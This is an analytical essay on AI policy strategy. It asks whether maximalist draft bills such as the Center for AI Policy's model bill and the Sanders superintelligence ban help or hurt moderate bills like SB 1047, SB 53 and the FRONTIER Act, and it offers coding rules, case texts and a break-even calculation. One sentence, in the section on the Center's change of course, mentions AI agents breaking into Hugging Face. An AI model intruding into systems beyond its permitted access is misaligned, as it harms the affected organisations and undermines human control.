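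κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and each marks 10 as mentioning the draft, but they have only 6 of those in common. They agree on 92 articles overall, but because each marks 90% as not mentioning the draft, they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. That is too low for most purposes, and many researchers want about 0.8.

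The articles that never mention the draft ban may be the most important ones to count, because neither contrast nor association can affect a reader who has not heard of it. If 30 of 200 articles on the FRONTIER Act mention the ban, someone who reads one at random has a 15% chance of learning about it there. If reading about the ban changed a person's support for the Act by four points, the average effect across all such readers would be 0.6 points. A congressional aide who reads ten of the articles has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The same coverage could therefore leave most voters unaffected and still reach most people who work on the bill.

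### Twelve texts

Twelve texts show how the codes work. Neil Chilson's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in Reason in mid-2024, attacked both the model bill and SB 1047. Green-Lowe (2024), the Center for AI Policy's executive director, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, defending the model bill. PJ Media's *Sen. Bernie Sanders Calls for a Pause* (2025) and Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'* are commentaries on Sanders's campaign against data centres.

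The other eight date from September 2026. Three are news reports from the Los Angeles Times, WLRN and Scripps News (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The remaining five are critical pieces: Marcus's *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*; Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign*; The Blaze's *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*; an article on the ban's backers from the conservative site RedState; and Matthew Petti's Reason article on the AI safety movement.

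| Text | Date | Maximalist proposal | Milder option beside it | Code | Who connects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason (Chilson) | May–July 2024 | Model bill | SB 1047 | Merged | Author |
| Green-Lowe | 8 July 2024 | Model bill | None | No connection | – |
| PJ Media | 18 December 2025 | Pause on data centres | Monitoring by "responsible adults" | Contrasted | Author |
| Dossier | Spring 2026 | Data centre moratorium | A disclosure rule or safety standard | Contrasted | Author |
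| Marcus | 3 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | A federal AI agency | Contrasted | Author |
| Townhall | 4 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | None | No connection | – |
| The Blaze | 4 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | None | No connection | – |
| RedState | 14 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | AI Kill Switch Act | Merged, with a contrast in a quotation | Author; David Sacks |
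| WLRN | 16 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act and others | Listed | Reporter |
| Reason (Petti) | 22 September 2026 | A ban on uncontrolled research | Regulation that AI executives want | Merged, as one movement | Author |
| Los Angeles Times | 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | "Less sweeping" rules | Contrasted | Reporter |
| Scripps News | 23 September 2026 | Superintelligence ban | FRONTIER Act, AI Kill Switch Act | Listed | Reporter |

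These texts illustrate the codes. Several were chosen because they seemed likely to connect the two kinds of bill, so the counts don't show how common contrast or merging is in coverage. The Townhall and Blaze pieces don't mention a moderate bill, so the sampling rules above would exclude them.

### Opponents who merged the bills

Chilson's article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, is the clearest example of an opponent using a maximalist draft against a moderate bill. He presents the model bill and SB 1047 as products of one radical faction of effective altruism, a movement that began by asking how charity can do the most good per dollar. He describes the model bill's permits, registry of AI chips and emergency powers to seize hardware, then calls SB 1047's language "milder" but its likely effect "similarly authoritarian".

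Chilson calls SB 1047's milder language deceptive and suggests that it partly explains why the bill had already passed the state Senate. A coder who stopped reading at "milder" would record a contrast, so coding rules should tell coders to go by the writer's conclusion in such cases.

Chilson uses the model bill as evidence of what people behind both bills want, not to predict that SB 1047 would lead to a permit system. He remarks that extremists rarely propose legislation that shows how far they would go. He also quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Without the model bill, he could still have called SB 1047's supporters extreme, but he would have had no legal text to quote and no basis for several of his most alarming paragraphs.

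The article appeared between the Senate vote of 21 May 2024 and Green-Lowe's reply of 8 July, so Assembly members could have read it before they voted in August. The timing alone does not show that the article lost the bill any votes.

In his reply, Green-Lowe disputed three of Chilson's claims. He wrote that the model bill exempts weather forecasting systems, that it does not make all open-source projects track their users, and that the emergency powers would lapse after two months, not six, without presidential approval. He was defending his own organisation's bill and did not mention SB 1047, so nobody in the exchange pointed out that the California bill required no permits.

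RedState's article of 14 September 2026 connects two bills through money and advice, not through their provisions. It quotes a line from TIME magazine that ControlAI, a London campaign group, wrote the British superintelligence bill and "consulted on" the American one, and a commentator who turns this into the stronger claim that the American bill "was drafted in London". The article then links ControlAI to the AI company Anthropic through an investor, Jaan Tallinn, and Anthropic to Representative Ted Lieu through $49,000 in donations from its employees. Lieu wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models.

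Even if all these links are accurate, they do not show that Anthropic wanted a ban. Employees can donate to a politician for many reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly rejected a halt two months later. But the argument can produce an association effect even if it is unsound, because readers who accept it may see a bipartisan shutdown bill and a permanent ban as parts of one campaign.

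The same article quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, who wrote that slower development would allow "a more intelligent conversation about regulation" than Sanders's demand to shut everything down. But Sacks wanted companies to slow down on their own and objected to a regulatory approval process, so his contrast favours voluntary restraint over an audit law. Coders should therefore record each speaker's statement separately, because a single code for the article would lose either the author's view or Sacks's.

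Petti's article in Reason links people more than it links bills. He argues that AI researchers and the "doomers" who fear extinction hold nearly the same beliefs, and that would-be regulators, including the industry's own leaders, are pushing to keep AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly. An opponent can make this argument about any safety bill whose supporters worry about catastrophe, whether or not a maximalist draft exists.

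Early coverage of SB 1047 gave opponents similar material. Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024) noted that the bill had the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent researchers who have long warned of existential risk. Reporters could connect the bill with fears of extinction just by describing its supporters. In July, Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024) presented the dispute as one between safety and innovation.

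### What the contrasts favoured

When writers did contrast a maximalist proposal with something milder, they often preferred something other than a transparency or audit bill. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote on the day of the announcement that the ban "clearly goes too far". He said the country certainly needed an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. That position is milder than a permanent ban but stricter than the FRONTIER Act, and a bill that imposed such a pause would count as a maximalist draft.

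PJ Media's commentary gives more support to the contrast hypothesis because its conservative author is hostile to Sanders. He rejects a pause or ban on data centre construction but says that Sanders has "half of a good idea" and that responsible adults should monitor the industry. Sanders's demand may have prompted him to look for a milder alternative. But just before conceding that Sanders is half right, he notes that technology companies were putting $200 million into the 2026 midterms to keep Congress from interfering, which is a reason to favour oversight regardless of what Sanders had proposed.

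One condition for lifting the data centre moratorium is a law under which the federal government would approve AI products before their release. The Dossier commentary objects that this is "not a safety standard or a regulatory disclosure rule" but a licensing system that could lead to censorship. The commentary mentions disclosure to make the moratorium look worse and does not express support for disclosure rules. Still, the sponsor of a disclosure bill could fairly reply to such opponents that it lacks the feature they object to most.

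News reports contrasted the bills less strongly. The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times referred to "even less sweeping AI regulations", which places the ban at one end of a range. WLRN and Scripps News described the ban alongside the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act without ranking them. Readers of these reports could compare the bills themselves, and an experiment like the one described earlier could test whether they did.

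Scripps News also quoted Representative Lori Trahan telling CNN that the FRONTIER Act "doesn't work on the voluntary system". She was therefore presenting her bill as tougher than companies' promises, not as milder than Sanders's proposed ban. Coders should not record this as a contrast between the two bills, even though both appear in an article about the ban.

A draft can also draw attention away from other bills. In April 2026 the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, compared Sanders's 13-page moratorium with a 291-page draft of a national AI framework from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The author thought Blackburn's draft mattered more and was getting less attention. This is one observer's impression, but counting articles on each bill before and after Sanders introduced his on 25 March could test it.

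### Whether the labels came before the drafts

If opponents called a moderate bill a licence or a ban before the maximalist draft existed, they did not get the label from the draft. The best-documented case involves the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. Its statement *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* warned that SB 1047 would create a state division to "certify AI models before they can be trained". The statement refers to the bill's introduction "on Thursday", which was 8 February 2024. *A brewing battle over AI* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), a Politico newsletter of 12 February, reported that the group had already condemned the bill.

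The text of the statement does not contain the word "licensing", but its web address includes the words "new calif bill requires ai licensing". Websites often generate such addresses from the original headline, so the group probably used the label in February. The label was in use by 14 March, when *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark* (He, 2024) linked to that address, 26 days before the Center for AI Policy published its model bill.

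Before the model bill appeared, opponents were already claiming that SB 1047 would halt AI development. In a letter of 11 March to the state Senate's Judiciary Committee, the Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that one provision would stop development of the models SB 1047 covered, and that this seemed to be its "transparent aim".

The original text of SB 1047 gave these accusations some basis, although "licensing" was an exaggeration. According to He, a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities, then submit a certification to the state. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not begin training. But the developer would have made that decision itself, and the new state division would have reviewed certifications, not issued permits.

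In an analysis for its hearing on 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection sought to correct a "misconception" about SB 1047, stating that the bill did not create a state-sponsored licensing regime or ban AI above a computing threshold. This denial is not clear evidence of an association effect, even though the model bill was public by then. Before the model bill came out, the trade group had already accused SB 1047 of both licensing and halting AI, and the committee did not attribute the misconception to any particular source.

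Supporters of SB 1047 described it as reasonable from the start. Gardiner and Korte reported in February that Wiener was calling it a reasonable set of regulations. A month later, a leader of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored the bill, told He that the sponsors wanted to address the greatest harms "in a politically reasonable way". A researcher who found similar language after April therefore could not attribute it to a contrast with the model bill.

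The test rules out only the model bill as an influence, not other maximalist proposals. The licensing proposals that Sam Altman and two senators made in 2023 could have suggested the word to the Chamber of Progress. Critics also had research papers to attack. An undated post in the newsletter From the New World interprets a July 2023 paper on AI regulation as a call for authoritarian control. If the post predates April 2024, Chilson's charge of authoritarianism was not new either.

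A draft can also make an old label more common or more convincing. Coders could check this by comparing the share of opponents' statements that use the label before and after publication. Suppose the share calling SB 1047 a licence or a halt rose from 30% before 9 April to 45% afterwards. Wiener was weakening the bill over the same months, so changes in its text would poorly explain the rise. If the rise was concentrated in statements that cite the model bill, that would be fairly good evidence that the model bill strengthened the attack. A similar rise in statements that never mention it would suggest a growing campaign against SB 1047 in general.

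The Chamber of Progress's later statements suggest that the model bill did not become central to its case. The group's *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, published after the Assembly vote in August 2024, compared SB 1047 with *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Its *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) called the bill "heavy-handed" and listed allies including NetChoice and TechFreedom. The model bill, a real draft law with criminal penalties, would have been a stronger comparison than a film, so the group either did not know about it, did not think legislators would care, or did not need it.

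SB 1047 itself later became the cautionary example. The California Chamber of Commerce argues on its AI policy page that no bill better showed the danger of over-regulation. Supporters of SB 53 contrasted it with SB 1047. In 2025 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Both sides in California used as their example a bill that legislators had debated and voted on, rather than a draft without a sponsor.

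The same test is harder to apply to the superintelligence ban, because Sanders had been calling for a pause on data centres since at least December 2025. For example, House Speaker Mike Johnson's word "moratorium" appears in the title of Sanders's March bill but not in the title of the ban. Coders would have to record which proposal a speaker most plausibly meant, or mark it "unclear".

Early opponents mostly attacked the ban's own contents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned on the day of the announcement that a ban would hand China a strategic advantage (*Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness*, 2026). Townhall's columnist claimed that the bill's definition of superintelligence could cover everyday computers and phones. In November, Reason objected that AI already in use has traits the bill would prohibit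 (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026).

Such attacks are only weak evidence that the ban left moderate bills unharmed. Neither chamber held a floor vote on the FRONTIER Act in 2026, so opponents had little need to connect it to the ban. They would have more reason to if a committee takes up the Act in 2027 while Sanders is promoting a revived ban.

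## Deciding whether to publish, back or disown a maximalist draft

An advocate with a maximalist draft should decide whether to publish it mainly on the basis of what it could achieve on its own. Its effect on moderate bills is probably small, and nobody can yet say with confidence whether it would help or harm them. The sponsor of a moderate bill can usually ignore the draft until undecided colleagues start asking about it. The main exceptions are when a vote is close or the same people are behind both texts.

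### What people in the field disagree about

Some people who work on AI policy think advocates should ask for small things first. Legislators and their staff have little time, so they judge a proposal partly by how credible its supporters seem. An extreme proposal can make its authors' allies look unreasonable too. Small wins may also last. A reporting rule, for example, creates an office with staff and legal powers that a later law can expand.

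Anton Leicht argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a radical flank helps moderates only if audiences clearly distinguish the two. He thinks audiences are very unlikely to do so in AI safety, partly because the same funders would probably support both. He was writing about a popular protest movement, which has more chances to embarrass its allies than a draft bill, but shared funders could link two bills just as easily.

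The best reply is that opponents don't need a maximalist draft to call a moderate bill extreme, as the early attacks on SB 1047 showed. Small wins can also be fragile. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced reporting requirements that some advocates hoped to build on, but the next president cancelled it. Green-Lowe, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, points to that reversal and prefers to work on Congress because it rarely repeals its own laws. That is a reason to favour laws over executive orders, but it applies to small laws as well as large ones.

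Green-Lowe made his case for concrete bills in a May 2025 fundraising post. He argues that warnings from leading AI figures alarmed Congress in spring 2023, but that the AI safety movement had no policy to offer and no network to promote one. He wanted a draft bill and contacts ready in case the next crisis prompted legislation, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the PATRIOT Act. He left most work on milder bills to other groups, because those bills already had broad support and those groups were better placed to advance them. The weakness of this plan is that nobody knows when a crisis will come, and an organisation has to survive until then.

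Others hold that advocates should ask for what they think is needed, whatever the effect on milder bills. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Connor Leahy and Gabe criticise people who privately want AI progress to stop but publicly support only what seems feasible. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* questions whether anyone can manage the range of politically acceptable ideas so precisely. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a 2026 reply to a later essay by Leicht, argues that a policy has to solve the problem, not just become law, to succeed. It describes transparency and auditing as clearly inadequate, and asks what would happen if an audit found a model too dangerous.

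A commenter on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* answers part of this argument by distinguishing people with moderate beliefs from people who pursue radical beliefs by moderate means. An advocate can openly say that AI development should stop and still work on an audit bill. Honesty requires advocates to answer truthfully about their aims, but it doesn't require them to publish a bill.

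Green-Lowe's position was in between. His group spoke openly about catastrophic risk but did not ask for a ban or a pause, because raising either with congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". Staff were more receptive to mandatory audits. So for Green-Lowe, the draft he promoted and Chilson called authoritarian was already a compromise.

### The Center for AI Policy's change of course

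The Center for AI Policy published a maximalist model bill and later took a milder approach, although its history cannot show what would have happened without the bill. On 24 July 2024, fifteen weeks after releasing the bill, the group announced three short proposals on cybersecurity, emergency preparedness and whistleblowers. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) attributes the milder approach to the short congressional calendar and election-year divisions. It does not mention a bad reaction to the model bill.

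The Center for AI Policy kept its larger aims. In April 2025 it released the Responsible AI Act, which Green-Lowe describes as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. A government office could still have blocked a model's release if it was not satisfied with the audit. The group called the bill "relatively ambitious" and directed congressional offices that wanted less to three "bite-sized" policies. It also offered to split the bill up or let offices use the text without its name.

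The model bill does not seem to have shut the group out of Congress. Green-Lowe reports 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted the group's edits to their own bills, and three sponsors quoted its support for their bills in press releases. A sponsor who thought the group's name was damaging would probably have left it out. But these figures come from a fundraising appeal, Green-Lowe could not identify the offices that accepted edits, and the edited bills did not pass.

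Money was the greater problem for the Center for AI Policy. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour call, but in 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Funders including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund declined to support it. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed at least $133,000 a month. In June it stopped most of its active operations and laid off most of its staff, keeping a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal bills. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

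The draft came out in April 2024 and donors were still generous that year, which does not fit well with the idea that they punished the group for it. According to Green-Lowe, the funders who declined offered no specific criticisms. Some preferred other projects, and some no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety. The group had also lost much of its original volunteer team early on. A commenter who works in government relations suggested that hostile coverage of AI safety donors may have made them cautious, but did not know whether it had influenced these decisions. If it did, the association effect reached the group through its donors rather than through Congress.

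The crisis Green-Lowe had been preparing for arguably came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By then his group had been largely inactive for a year. The main Senate negotiators worked from an older bill of their own. They may also have drawn on the Center's text, which offices were free to use without credit, but a prepared draft is much less useful when nobody is left to explain it.

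### A break-even calculation

An advocate can compare the possible effects of publication with a simple rule. Let V be the value of publishing the draft apart from any effect on the moderate bill, after subtracting the costs. Let p be the chance that publication helps the moderate bill and G the gain if it does, and let q be the chance that it harms the bill and L the loss. The advocate should publish if:

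V + p × G > q × L

All the values need the same unit, so one point here is the value of raising the moderate bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. The numbers below are illustrative.

Suppose publication has a 20% chance of raising the moderate bill's prospects by four points and a 20% chance of lowering them by six. The expected loss is 0.20 × 6 − 0.20 × 4 = 0.4 points, so V has to be greater than 0.4.

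The draft's own value, V, could come from Congress enacting it after a later crisis. Suppose publication raises the chance that Congress eventually enacts the draft by one percentage point, and the advocate thinks the resulting law would be worth three times as much as the moderate one. Ignoring costs, V is 1 × 3 = 3 points, well above the expected loss of 0.4. If publication raises the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, V is 0.3 and the advocate should not publish. The break-even increase is 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13 percentage points.

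The table keeps V at three points and changes the other numbers.

| Situation | Chance and size of help | Chance and size of harm | Expected effect on the moderate bill | Total with V = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects small | 20%, 4 points | 20%, 6 points | −0.4 | +2.6 |
| Both effects small, harm more likely | 10%, 4 points | 40%, 6 points | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Close vote, with opponents looking for a target | 10%, 4 points | 50%, 15 points | −7.1 | −4.1 |
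| A company needs a reason to compromise | 40%, 10 points | 10%, 10 points | +3.0 | +6.0 |

In the first two rows, one advocate thinks help and harm are equally likely and the other thinks harm is four times as likely, yet both should publish. When both effects are small, the answer depends mostly on V, which is also what people in the field disagree about most. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* might value a strong law at a hundred times as much as a transparency law, which would make V 100 points in the example above.

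For Leicht, V could be negative. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises his view that politicians would probably enact a "second-best" pause that applied to one country and lacked export controls or limits on companies' internal use of AI. He considers that worse than no pause. If he is right, an advocate should not publish a pause bill even if it would have no effect on moderate bills. Sanders's data centre bill includes export restrictions, but Congress could remove them. Before publishing, an advocate should therefore ask whether the draft would still be worth having if legislators kept only its most popular parts.

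Advocates also have reasons to distrust their own estimates. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* argues that radicals mostly address people who know little about AI and cannot test their arguments, while moderates who work with AI companies face well-informed critics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of stopping AI development, replied that moderates are selected for holding beliefs that sound moderate. Both could be right, so an advocate could ask someone who counts votes for the moderate bill to estimate p and q, and a sceptic of the draft to estimate V.

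### Publication, name and timing

An advocate who is unsure can start by briefing congressional offices privately, because publishing a draft cannot be undone. Private briefings also give opponents no text to quote, and advocates can use them to influence a bill while its sponsors are still writing it. In September 2026, according to Semafor, AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the unpublished text of the bipartisan Senate bill. A detailed maximalist draft could supply individual clauses at that stage, such as a definition or a rule on auditors' independence.

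V should therefore include only the value that publication adds over private briefing. If staff on the relevant committees already have the text, publishing it may add little to its chance of being used in a crisis. Publication would mainly add press coverage and public support, which matter more for a draft that needs a mass movement behind it. Keeping the draft secret is also risky, since a leaked draft could look worse than one the group had openly defended.

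The next table gives the main channel for each choice and an early sign that it is going wrong.

| Choice | Main channel | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the text | Attention, with a risk of association | Undecided legislators repeat opponents' comparisons with the draft |
| Brief offices privately | Contrast, among staff who see both texts | No office asks for another meeting or uses any of the wording |
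| Publish under an advocacy group's name | Contrast, mostly among specialists | Reporters write about the group's donors instead of its proposals |
| Publish under legislators' names | Attention, and pressure on companies to accept a milder law | Members of the other party withdraw from the moderate bill |
| Publish well before the moderate bill's vote | Attention and contrast | The moderate sponsor spends hearings answering questions about the draft |
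| Publish during the final days before the vote | Association and mobilised opponents | Supporters ask for a delay or give the draft as a reason for doubt |
| Publish after the moderate bill is signed | None for that bill's passage | Opponents cite the draft when they seek repeal or preemption |

Putting a legislator's name on a draft makes it more visible but also ties it to that person's party and reputation. Sponsors from both parties, such as Hawley and Blumenthal, reduce the risk that one party will reject every related bill. An advocacy group's name is less partisan, but press coverage may focus on the group's donors. If the draft and the moderate bill share funders or staff, disclosing this early is safer than letting opponents expose it.

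Releasing a maximalist draft days before a vote may produce the strongest contrast with the moderate bill, but it leaves the moderate sponsor no time to explain the difference. A reasonable compromise is to publish before committee hearings, when members can still ask questions and amend the bill. A group that waits until after the vote should also wait for the signature, because a governor or president may still be deciding.

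Leicht predicted in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that after the midterms both parties would feel they had to act on AI in 2027. That would give a new maximalist draft more readers. But Sanders plans to revive his ban in January, so legislators will already have an extreme proposal to compare with moderate bills. A second would probably add little contrast, so an advocate would need to justify it by its content.

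### The moderate sponsor's options

If few undecided legislators have heard of the draft, the sponsor should ignore it, because denying a connection would alert them to it. Ignoring it is no longer enough when the same question keeps coming up in meetings, or when committee staff feel obliged to correct a false description, as they did for SB 1047.

At that point the sponsor can disown the draft by publicly separating the bill from it. The aim is to weaken the association between the two and, if the audience already knows the draft, to strengthen the contrast. Leicht similarly thinks funders and policy organisations should keep a clear distance from efforts to build a popular movement. The Texas campaign that McCammon and colleagues studied suggests that distancing can work.

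Recent examples of disowning in AI safety have been more about tactics than demands. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI, an activist group, "unequivocally condemns" a violent attack by a man who had reportedly posted in its public chat forum. Condemnation is appropriate for violence, but not for colleagues who have introduced a bill. A sponsor can instead say how the bills differ, for example that SB 53 requires no permit and gives no official the power to halt a model.

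A statement disowning the draft has to be accurate. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act could not truthfully say that their bill contains no power to stop development, but they could point to the limits on its suspension orders. A sponsor who privately hopes for eventual licensing should not promise that the bill will never lead to it. Disowning the draft can also lose votes from legislators who support both proposals. Disowning has failed if coverage of the draft increases while undecided legislators stay undecided, or if strong supporters of regulation start to leave.

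A sponsor who agrees with the draft could instead back both it and the moderate bill. The Center for AI Policy did something similar from the maximalist side, endorsing about a dozen milder bills while promoting its own. Backing both is honest and keeps the coalition together, but it makes any later denial of a connection to the draft hard to believe. This option suits a sponsor whose undecided colleagues mostly think the moderate bill is too weak.

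The last option is to use the draft as a bargaining threat, telling companies that they can accept audits now or face a harsher law later. This works only if the sponsor can make the harsher law less likely when companies accept. Wiener could offer that in California because he wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Trahan cannot promise that Sanders will drop his ban if companies accept the FRONTIER Act.

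The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would end only once a new regulator had set rules, so companies that thought the bill might pass would have a reason to help design that regulator. But they could not negotiate an end to the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence.

A threat has failed if companies respond by funding opponents or seeking preemption, or if they accept the moderate bill only after removing its main duties. It is also hard for a sponsor to threaten companies with a maximalist draft while disowning it. A sponsor who tells Republicans that the moderate bill has nothing to do with a ban, but tells companies that they will get a ban if it fails, should expect each audience to learn what the other was told.
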